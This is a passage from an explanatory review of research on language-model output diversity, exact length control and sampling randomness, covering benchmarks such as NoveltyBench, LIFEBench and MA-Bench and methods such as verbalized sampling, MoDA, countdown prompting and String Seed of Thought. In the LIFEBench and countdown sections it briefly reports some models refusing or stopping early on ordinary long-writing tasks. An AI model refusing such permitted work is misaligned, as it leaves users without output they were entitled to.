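To look at ideas more directly, they had a language model label what each response to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 models, and in 90.2% of the responses they obtained from the original study. The responses are heavily concentrated, but neither study has a human baseline to show whether the concentration is excessive. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small human pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. If 90% of people also chose it, a model that chose it 90% of the time would be repetitive and well calibrated to human writing, like the 90/10 sampler above.

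The 15 models included several from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the average similarity within a model was still 0.805. Asking for more originality had mixed results. Five reworded prompts, including one that asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés, spread the embeddings out considerably. With the strongest wordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 at best, which could be chance. (The effective number is e^H, where H is the entropy with natural logarithms. It is 2 for a 50/50 split and 1.38 for a 90/10 split.)

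Post-training is again a likely cause. West and Potts found that base models did better than aligned ones at creativity as well as randomness. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 at several sizes in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked each model for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and measured the variety of the settings, genres, main characters and other features. Variety increased with size in the base models but decreased with size in the instruction-tuned ones. The decline with size on NoveltyBench therefore probably comes from how post-training affects large models, since size alone has the opposite effect.

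### How probability is spread over valid answers

When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature seems the obvious remedy for such a model, and they explain why it often disappoints. They give every model two scores. Validity is the total probability of all valid responses. Diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by the number that exist:

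diversity = e^H / |V|

where V is the set of valid responses and H is the entropy after setting the invalid ones aside. A model that names each US state equally often, and never names anything else, scores 1 on both. One that always says "Texas" has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/50. The definition treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which suits states but not the 90/10 target, where a perfect sampler would score only 0.69 for diversity and a 50/50 sampler would score 1.

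They trace the lack of variety to two faults in the next-token distribution. One is that some invalid tokens rank above valid ones, so top-k, top-p and similar cutoffs must either exclude some valid tokens or let in invalid ones.

To check whether a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced it to continue a text with each of many candidate tokens, let it finish greedily, and had another language model judge the result. Valid tokens appeared far down the list, mixed with invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better. A strict cutoff therefore excludes a larger share of valid responses as the text gets longer. If it keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the valid responses remain reachable.

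The other fault is the shape of the distribution. Even when all the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones, the top few have most of the probability, and thousands of invalid tokens form a long tail. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the top tokens but also makes the invalid tokens more likely.

Suppose a model is asked for a random digit. The ten digits are its most probable tokens, and each token has 0.63 times the probability of the one ranked above it. The top digit gets 37%, the tenth gets 0.6%, and the invalid tokens share 1%, which gives a diversity of 0.56. Doubling the temperature raises diversity to 0.82 but also raises the invalid share to 10%. For a string of three digits, the same change raises diversity from 0.18 to 0.56 and lowers validity from 0.97 to 0.73. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general limit for distributions that decay in this way. As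 the required validity approaches 1, diversity can be at most about (1/2)ᵐ, where m is the number of steps that offer a real choice.

A test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to separate errors in ranking from errors in shape. The researchers tried many temperatures with a cutoff that used the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. This was enough for perfect validity and diversity when the task was to name a random US state, so the ranking was right and only the shape was wrong. The same cutoff did not solve the random-number task, so the ranking was also a problem there.

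This explains why temperature is an imprecise tool, but not how training produces the two faults. The evidence on stories is weaker than that on states and digits, because it relies on a language model to judge what is valid.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, changes the prompt instead. In its main example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke about a mugging. When the prompt adds the sentence "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities," the model writes five different jokes in one response, with stated probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

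A model that always gives its most likely response can still produce variety within that response, as with lists of coin flips. The most likely response to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes. The paper argues that asking for probabilities also helps, because the most likely answer then approximates the distribution of jokes that the model learned in pretraining.

In creative writing, the method increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human ratings improved by 25.7%, and more capable models benefited more. The researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

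They blame the original collapse on typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for a response as its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = q(y) + w log p₀(y)

Here q is the true quality, p₀ is the base model's distribution and w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the penalised objective from the previous section, with penalty weight b, gives

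p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + w/b) × exp(q(y)/b).

For two equally good answers, training raises the base model's odds to the power 1 + w/b. If w is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the power is 3, and a 70/30 preference becomes roughly 93/7. Equal rewards would leave the odds unchanged, so even a small preference for familiar answers is enough to shift the odds between equally good ones.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and w was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. This is decent evidence of a preference for typical text, although equally correct answers aren't always equally good, and the more typical one may also be clearer.

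Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. It raises the odds of equally good answers to a power, which keeps their ranking the same, but Ansari found that the number Qwen3-1.7B gave most often changed from 17 to 15 after tuning. Mistral 7B also collapsed without any preference training.

*Verbalized Sampling* notes that quality drops when one response contains too many candidates, so a large set takes several calls, and different calls may produce the same jokes. A user who needs only one joke must still generate five and then pick one using a random number from outside the model. The stated probabilities can also be unreliable. In the coffee example, they add up to only 0.62, and Arabi and colleagues found that a small model's written probabilities were far from the target.

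Springer and colleagues tested a related method. They told models to write several stories in one conversation and make them diverse. This increased variety, but instruction-tuned models still produced less variety than their base versions. The researchers did not ask the models for probabilities, so the result isn't direct evidence against verbalized sampling.

### Training for variety and quality together

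A model can exploit a reward for variety alone by producing varied nonsense, so training methods tie the reward for variety to quality. DivPO, a form of preference training, uses rare, good responses as the preferred examples and common, poor ones as the rejected examples. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so a response has to do well on both.

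*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a third method, MoDA, which gives each call a different number through the system prompt, such as "You are role 3." During training, six numbered roles answer the same request. Each response earns a reward for quality. If its quality is above a threshold, which depends on how well the original model answers that prompt, it also earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make responses look different.

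The numbers make it possible to coordinate answers across calls, which identical prompts do not allow. If role 1 favours one answer and role 2 another, the responses differ even with no randomness. The 2024 forum post also numbered its queries, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no consistent rule for using the numbers. MoDA trains the model to follow one. Adding role numbers to the original model's prompts, without this training, gave much less variety.

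The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with DivPO and DARLING for comparison. The diversity column below shows the average distance between embeddings on open-ended requests. The accuracy column shows the average across seven general tests, such as school mathematics, with one ordinary answer per question. Reasoning was off.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.132 | 62.9% |
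| DARLING | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MoDA did much better than the competing methods, but its developers made the versions of those methods used in the comparison. DARLING's loss of accuracy also depended on the training data. When the training prompts were chosen according to DARLING's published recipe, its accuracy was 62.7%, almost the same as the original model's, and its diversity was 0.185. In a simpler test, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades from MoDA and 18 from the original model.

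The loss of quality is clearer with reasoning on, when MoDA raised diversity on NoveltyBench prompts from 0.258 to 0.800 but lowered the quality score from 4.90 to 3.39. DivPO's general accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. On proposals for new scientific papers, MoDA with reasoning off raised diversity only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

MoDA's bonus does not depend on the requested frequencies. Suppose six roles answer a request for 90% A and 10% B, and five answer A while one answers B. Only the B earns a bonus, because any repeated answer is at zero distance from an identical answer. The B would earn the same bonus if the user had asked for 99% A.

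Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing it afterwards. In their view, ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer but also passes on the narrow range of subjects in the training examples. They separate the two:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

For a prompt x, R determines the subject matter z (a topic, a place, the people involved) and Q generates the response y. Fine-tuning should change Q and leave R as it was after pretraining.

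To make this possible, they add short tags to the pretraining documents, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". The fine-tuning examples also have tags, but the training ignores errors in predicting them, so it does not directly train the model's choice of tags. When the finished model gets a request, it first writes tags and then a response that matches them.

In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned models on short stories with 48, 14 or 5 topics. With fewer topics, the ordinary model's stories became less varied, but the drop was much smaller for the tagged model. In the main experiment, a tagged model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base model. A tagged model with 1 billion parameters closed only about 56%.

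The tags had little effect on quality. The larger tagged model averaged 62.3% on general tests, against 62.4% for the ordinary one, and scored a point higher on school mathematics. The much bigger drawback is that developers can't simply add the method to an existing model, because the tags have to be there from pretraining onwards. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only at fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model lost more than half of the gain. The experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the extra variety would survive preference training or reinforcement learning.

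## Exact lengths

Each response can meet an exact length target on its own, so it doesn't matter that separate calls can't coordinate. A program can count the words in each response and retry until the count is right. This wouldn't work for a 70/30 coin flip, because a single result can't be checked against the target split.

Language models miss exact lengths even when instructed to hit them. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for texts with exact target lengths between 1 and 1,000 words, and it produced exactly the requested number of words 1.9% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a program that kept asking until the length was right would need about 53 attempts per text on average.

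### Targets, units and counting rules

A request for "exactly 200 words" requires the text to end on the 200th word. "At most 200 words" is much easier, since a model can satisfy it by writing less. "About 200 words" can be scored as pass or fail only after someone chooses a tolerance, such as 10%.

The difficulty of hitting an exact length also depends on the unit. The software that runs a model can count tokens perfectly, but few users care about tokens. Social media posts and form fields often have character limits, and characters are hard for a model to count because one token usually covers several of them. Sentences are easier to track, if only because there are fewer of them.

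Programs count words by different rules. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of length instructions, counts each unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes as a word, so "well-known" is two words. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at spaces, so "well-known" is one word, but a dash with spaces around it is also a word. An article with five terms like "well-known" could have 205 words by the first rule and 200 by the second. Some near misses may therefore come from a difference in counting rules, which a prompt can avoid by stating the rule.

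### From 16 words to 8,192

LIFEBench has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each task is paired with ten target lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and the model is told to write exactly, at most or at least that length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models, none newer than spring 2025.

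They use two scores. Length deviation (LD) is the relative error:

LD = (actual length − target length) / target length

Averages of LD can mislead, because a text that is 50% too long cancels one that is 50% too short. The length score (LS) for exact targets avoids this by turning each deviation into a number between 0 and 100:

LS = 100 × e^(5·LD) if the text is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2·LD) otherwise

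For a 200-word target, 180 words score 60.7 and 220 words score 81.9. The penalty for short texts is steeper because a user can delete extra words more easily than supply missing ones. At 100 words the score is 8.2, and at 300 it is 36.8. (An appendix gives 22.3 for a text 50% too long, which would require a constant of 3 instead of 2, so there is some doubt about the penalty behind the published scores.)

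For exact targets, 23 of the 26 models had an average length score below 60. A model would score about 60 if every text were 10% too short. The table shows the length scores of six models at five of the ten targets.

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
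| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |
| LongWriter, from Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 42.7 | 20.5 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 31.9 |

GPT-4o came reasonably close to the requested length up to about 1,000 words but missed by far more on longer requests. At 8,192 words, its average deviation was 86%, so it typically wrote about a seventh of the requested length.

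A model can get a decent length score while rarely producing a text of exactly the requested length. In Xie and Lee's tests on the exact-length part of LIFEBench, GPT-4.1 scored 62.9, but only 4.5% of its texts had exactly the right length.

Models scored much higher on the other two instructions, with 19 above 90 for "at most" and six for "at least". High scores on "at most" are weak evidence of length control, because a model that wrote 16 words every time would get 100. "At least" was hard only for long texts. At 8,192 words, 18 of the 26 models scored below 40, and some models refused the task or stopped early.

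### Rewording a five-word request

Zhan and colleagues tested very short targets by writing 100 simple requests for 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and sending each one to 13 models three times. They changed only the sentence that stated the length. At least GPT-5.5 ran without a reasoning phase. The results below pool 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and leave out the two Gemini models.

| Instruction, with N as the target | Exactly right | Average error in words |
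|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

Half the answers to the plain request were the wrong length, but those missed by only about 1.4 words on average. With the worst wording, the wrong answers missed the five-word target by about four words.

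Negative words can't be the whole problem, since "Do not fail to" did as well as the plain request. Zhan and colleagues also tested two other positive wordings on nine models, where the plain request scored 54.9%. A longer version that still contained "exactly N words" scored 48.2%, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst "avoid" wording.

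Rewording the request can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain request but fifth with "Use no word count except N", for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. A benchmark that uses a single template therefore partly measures how well each model handles that template.

### Current models and a 3,000-word limit

Most evidence on longer texts from the newest models concerns upper limits on length. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, has models write briefs of up to 3,000 words and records each brief's length before cutting off the excess. The middle columns give average lengths at three settings for how much the model reasons before writing.

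| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Briefs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,260 | 2,333 | 2,375 | 0 of 110 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,065 | 2,111 | 2,246 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,584 | 2,034 | 2,321 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 2,811 | – | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 3,654 | – | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,922 | 5,239 | 5,453 | 90 of 90 |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it clearly responded to the 3,000-word limit, and it left a margin of about 22%. That is a sensible way to respect a maximum, but it doesn't show that the model could stop at exactly 3,000 words. Fable 5.1's average is below the limit only because a content filter ended nine of its briefs, at least some of them very early.

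General ability doesn't explain the ranking, since Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the limit and Claude Opus 5 usually didn't. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash either. All four models with several effort settings wrote longer briefs at higher effort.

### Why models lose count

A common explanation for missed lengths is that models work in tokens while users count words, but this can't be the whole problem. A 200-word text might take 260 tokens, and the ratio depends on the vocabulary and the subject. Token targets need no conversion, so models would hit them easily if conversion were the only difficulty. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, found that models often misjudge the length of their own responses, and that feedback on length during writing improved token counts as well as word and sentence counts.

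A second explanation is that models have no reliable running count. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token and has no built-in counter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested for this problem by asking models to add a word count to the end of each text. Models that overshot a short target tended to report too few words, and models that fell short of a long target tended to report too many. Both errors brought the reported count closer to the requested one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested count even when its text was a different length.

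These reports are weak evidence about what happens while a model writes, because a model can copy the number from the prompt without using any internal count. Xie and Lee tested counting directly by showing 11 models single sentences of one to ten words. Accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words but below 20% for ten. However, they asked "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", so a model could reasonably have included punctuation or counted pieces of words.

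Newer models can count much further. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted items correctly up to about 317, with a few isolated slips, and then failed abruptly. The limit changed severalfold when the researchers changed the item or the separator. Counting a list of items isn't the same as counting while composing a sentence, but an inability to count to 200 no longer seems a safe explanation for every model's missed length targets.

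At least one older model keeps something like a count. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, nearly all its sentences were exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error at 24 words was under four words.

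To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the requested length. Suppose one prompt asks for eight words and the other for twelve, and the first seven words of the two sentences are the same. The researchers ran the twelve-word prompt, stopped before the eighth word, and replaced the network's internal values at the word after the number ("-word" in "12-word") with those from the eight-word prompt. This made the required last word much more likely to come next. The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then abruptly stopped, so the model must pass the information on at layer 18.

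At that layer, three attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one) read the target. One is most active early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle and the third peaks at the end. Their combined output rises as the target approaches. The swap is causal evidence that the model uses the stored length. The evidence for these particular heads is weaker because it is a correlation between their activity and the position in the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads active in haikus, in table cells of equal width and in a written-out list of coin tosses, where they track how much of the list remains.

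This model seems to keep an approximate count that is good enough for a short sentence but gradually loses precision, so "no running count" is too strong, at least for this model. The result may also explain part of the wording audit. The weakest wordings in the main comparisons ended in "exactly N" or "other than N", which leaves no word after the number for models to get the length from, if that is how they do it. Nobody has tested this connection, and it can't explain why the plain request failed half the time. Those requests may have failed because they required specific facts, while Llama could write any sentence that ended in the right word.

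Another proposed cause is that a model commits to its opening before it has planned the ending. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked for planning in Qwen2.5-7B by fitting a simple model to predict the length of the whole response from the network's internal values at the first token. The early layers held almost no information about length, but it appeared sharply around layer 10. Some information about the final length therefore exists from the start, although this doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B uses it to plan.

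Reasoning models offer another test, because they can write a draft and count its words before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in its thinking text for LIFEBench, and thinking raised its average score for exact targets from 55.4 to 61.3. Qwen3-235B also improved, from 52.1 to 57.7. But Qwen3-32B barely changed, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the ordinary one (44.0 against 48.4). Drafting helped Claude with short texts but wasn't enough for long ones. A lack of planning is probably part of the problem, but models still miss exact lengths when they can plan.

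The last explanation is that training biases models toward certain lengths. LongWriter is a good test because its developers trained existing models to produce long texts. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 22 points higher than the original at 8,192 words but 26 points lower at 16 words, and its overall average fell. Training on more long examples evidently shifted the lengths the model tends to write without making it better at hitting a requested length.

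Limits on output length explain less of the shortfall. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or close to the maximum for models with lower limits. Most models that failed stopped far short of the limit their provider advertised. The exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models, whose limits were low enough to restrict their output.

### Counting in the text itself

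If a model's internal count is unreliable, it can write the count down. Xie and Lee's prompt tells the model to put a number before every word, starting from the target and going down by one each time. A five-word sentence could look like this:

5 Rain 4 fell 3 all 2 afternoon 1 yesterday 0

A program then deletes the numbers and leaves "Rain fell all afternoon yesterday." At each step, the model only has to read the last number, write the next lower one and add a word, until it reaches 0, so it doesn't have to track how many words it has written. A 200-word text needs 201 numbers, so the output is much longer and costs more.

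For random texts of 1 to 1,000 words, the countdown raised the share with exactly the requested length from 1.9% to 94.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.3% to 78.0% for GPT-4o. Results were weaker when the text also had to answer a question. The table compares methods on GPT-4.1 for 175 requests with target lengths. Another model, o4-mini, judged the quality.

| Method | Exactly right | Average extra rounds | Quality |
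|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then countdown | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
| Repeated proposals, each accepted or rejected | 32.0% | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| Repeated attempts, with earlier ones in the conversation | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

(The abstract claims over 95% for the countdown on this test, but the detailed results give 74.9%.)

The countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality score by almost a point. Letting the model write a free draft first, in the same response, more than restored the quality but reduced accuracy by eight points. This fits the idea that models struggle to plan content and count at the same time.

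Long texts remain difficult even with the numbers visible. Over LIFEBench's ten exact targets, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact matches from 4.5% to 39.1%. Most failures were off by one, because the model had run a number and its word together. The countdown can also make the average error larger. On the 175 requests, it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of exact matches from 2.3% to 40.6%, but the model's average error rose from 23 words to 464, so some of its texts must have missed the target by a wide margin. o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers.

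*Plan-and-Write* (2025) prompts the model to count words as it drafts, then to turn the draft into coherent text in a second phase. Revising the draft could change the word count.

### Drafting, checking and revising

A program can count the words in a draft exactly. If the draft has 203 words and the target is 200, the program can prompt the model to cut three, which is a far smaller counting problem than writing 200 words from scratch. The revision can still miss the target, so the program recounts after each attempt and repeats the process until the text passes or the user stops it.

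The last two rows of the table above are loops of this kind, and they show that the design matters. If GPT-4.1 had a 9.7% chance on each of 15 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 78% of texts. The method of repeated proposals, which stopped after at most 15 rounds, succeeded on only 32%. Its attempts must have been too similar, or some requests much harder than the rest. Keeping the earlier attempts in the conversation doubled the success rate and gave the best quality, but required about eight more calls per text.

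Xiao and colleagues give the feedback during writing instead of afterwards, so the model can adjust before it finishes. They report more accurate lengths on summaries and biographies with no loss of quality. The method needs no training, although further fine-tuning helped it work on a wider range of tasks.

### Training on length

An exact length suits reinforcement learning well, because a program can score each response without a human judge. Zhang, Du and colleagues use this reward for a text of L words and a target of c:

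reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c)

For a 200-word request, a 180-word answer scores 0.9, a 200-word answer scores 1, and an answer of 400 words or more scores 0. Scoring responses one at a time works for length, although it is a problem for a 70/30 split.

They trained four small models on 8,732 requests for 10 to 4,000 words and compared several methods. The scores below are LIFEBench length scores, but they aren't comparable with the earlier table because the targets are under 4,000 words and the settings differ.

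| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 42.6 |
| Length reward | 54.1 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Length reward and counting practice (LARFT) | 66.4 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 77.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right length made every model worse. Zhang, Du and colleagues suspect that long examples dominated the training, and that correct examples alone don't teach a model where the boundary is. The reward does teach this, because it is higher for a 190-word answer than for a 150-word one.

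Their method, LARFT, adds counting practice, in which the model counts the words in a text it has just written and is corrected with the true count. This practice alone hardly changed length scores. Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. Adding the practice to the length reward raised scores by about four points when the practice came first and by more when the two ran together. Learning to count finished text therefore isn't enough to teach a model to stop at the right place, but it seems to make that skill easier to learn.

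The training also lowered average scores on four general tests by 1.45 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell much further, from 82.5 to 74.5, although the paper's text puts the largest loss at about two points.

Fine-tuning can do better when it teaches a procedure instead of an outcome. *Hansel* (2024) trains a model to count explicitly as it writes, much as the countdown prompt makes a model do without training. Xie and Lee say such methods give nearly exact control but need separate training for each task. In LARFT's comparison, however, two other methods of this kind, which build length markers or word counts into the training examples, did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

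A model can also receive a countdown as a numerical signal instead of visible text. In *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) found that a signal for the exact number of tokens left becomes unstable when a user requests lengths outside the training range. They replaced it with a signal for the share of the text already written, which worked better at new lengths. This share runs from 0 to 1 at any length, so training covers its range even when the requested length is new.

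### Token budgets for reasoning

Developers also want to control how long a model reasons before it answers, since every token adds time and expense. L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep its reasoning within a requested length. AALC, released later that year, also uses the reinforcement learning reward to trade accuracy against length.

Suppose a reward of this kind gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the reasoning misses its budget. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, which beats a wrong answer on budget. If it misses by 4,000 tokens, it earns −0.2, and the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on budget. A smaller penalty protects accuracy but enforces the budget less strictly.

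Reasoning budgets are easier to work with than word counts because software counts tokens exactly, without having to decide how to treat hyphenated words, and few users mind if the reasoning runs 50 tokens over. A model that keeps to its reasoning budget may still be bad at writing a 200-word answer.

### Controlling the end of the text

Decoding software can also control length through the token that marks the end of a text. It sets that token's probability to zero until the text reaches the target length, then stops generation, whatever the model has just written. This meets any token count every time, and a small program that keeps track of spaces can extend the method to word counts.

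However, the model generates text without any information about when the stop will come. Suppose it is writing "The committee approved the plan because the budget had finally recovered" and the limit is eight words. The output is "The committee approved the plan because the budget", which is the right length but incomplete. If the model is instead blocked from finishing early, it must add to text that is already complete, often by repeating itself.

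Less strict rules make the end token more likely near the target length, ideally at the end of a sentence. The text is then usually complete, but its length is only approximate. Xie and Lee note that these adjustments don't guarantee an exact length, especially in longer passages.

The damage from a hard stop depends on how far past the limit the model would have written. GPT-6 Astra's briefs in *MA-Bench* all ended before the limit and lost nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 words at medium effort, so a cut at 3,000 removes over two-fifths of a typical brief, including any conclusion.

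## Prompts, decoding settings and outside random numbers

Decoding software can enforce a length by counting tokens as they appear, but it can't check a 70/30 split within a single response. A user who can't retrain the model therefore needs another way to get draws in the right proportions. The randomness can come from the decoder as it picks tokens, or from an outside program that puts random numbers into the prompt or applies them to the model's output.

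### Temperature and other decoding settings

Raising the temperature seems the natural cure for a model that keeps giving one answer. For a 70/30 split between two answers, the temperature has to be

T = gap / ln(0.7/0.3) = gap / 0.847,

where the gap is the difference between their logits. A gap of 14 needs a temperature of 16.5. GPT-4o's gap was 14.75 when Jang and colleagues gave it the 70/30 instruction, so it would need about 17.4, and OpenAI's interface stops at 2. At 2, the less likely answer would still come up only once in about 1,600 calls.

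Someone who runs a model on their own machine can set T to 17, but this flattens the probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens have logits 30 below the top answer. At T = 1, their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At T = 17.4, they have almost all the probability, and the model outputs A or B about once in 12,500 calls.

Blocking every token except A and B would prevent this, but the right temperature would still change with the target. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of at least 56 for a five-way target whose two most likely answers should have probabilities of 40% and 30%. No finite temperature turns unequal logits into an even split. Drawing A or B with a random number generator is also much easier than measuring the gap, working out the temperature and blocking the other tokens.

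Changing the temperature doesn't help either when the model favours the wrong answer. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. At any temperature, heads would come up on at least half of all flips.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports similar results from broader tests on Qwen3 models, with temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. For uniform targets, every p-value stayed close to zero. The highest p-value for a bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. The frequencies did move closer to the target at high temperatures, though p-values this small don't show it. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models often failed to put their number in the required format and produced more numbers of absurd size.

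Arabi and colleagues tested temperature under very favourable conditions, using the correct distribution to pick the best value separately for each of 100 targets. The median excess TV (the error beyond what chance would produce) fell 19%, from 0.589 to 0.478. Verbalized sampling, which has the model write out answers with probabilities, reduced the median to 0.518. Discarding invalid answers and rescaling the rest gave 0.600, which was no improvement.

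They also computed the model's exact answer probabilities for 27 smaller targets. These probabilities were already off target before any sampling, with a median TV of 0.37, and the decoder sampled from them accurately.

### A random string written by the model

A model may assign nearly all the probability to "tails" when a user requests a coin flip, yet spread it over many options for the next character of a meaningless string. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) use that spread by prompting the model to write a random string first and then compute its answer from the string.

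Suppose the target is 30% heads and 70% tails, and the model writes "mK4z". Computers store these four characters as the numbers 109, 75, 52 and 122, called ASCII codes. The codes add up to 358, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10. If remainders from 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails. If the last character were "r" (114), the total would be 350 and the remainder 0, so the answer would be heads.

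The decoder still supplies all the chance here, but it makes many small choices instead of one lopsided one. Their total can be much fairer than any single choice. For a fair coin, only whether the total is odd or even matters. Let each character have an even code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is even when both are even or both are odd, which has probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. For n characters the probability is

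(1 + 0.4ⁿ)/2,

so five characters bring it to 50.5%. A character that never varies does no harm, since it only shifts the total.

Misaki and Akiba prove a more general result. Let the remainder take M values, with M prime, and let dᵢ be the TV distance between the remainder of the i-th character and a uniform one. The distance of the final remainder from uniform is then at most

½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ),

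apart from sampling noise. This shrinks as the string grows, provided most of the dᵢ are below ½. The proof assumes independent characters, while a language model chooses each one in light of those before it. A second theorem allows such dependence, but it needs every character to stay possible at every step, and it needs a rule for turning strings into numbers that someone has picked at random from a suitable family. Models pick their own rules, so the theorems explain why the method can work without guaranteeing that it will.

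The experiments compared the string prompt with a plain request on five models, with ten runs of 100 calls each. They measured mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is 0 for a perfect match. The table gives it in thousandths for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one at 36% and the others at 8% each.

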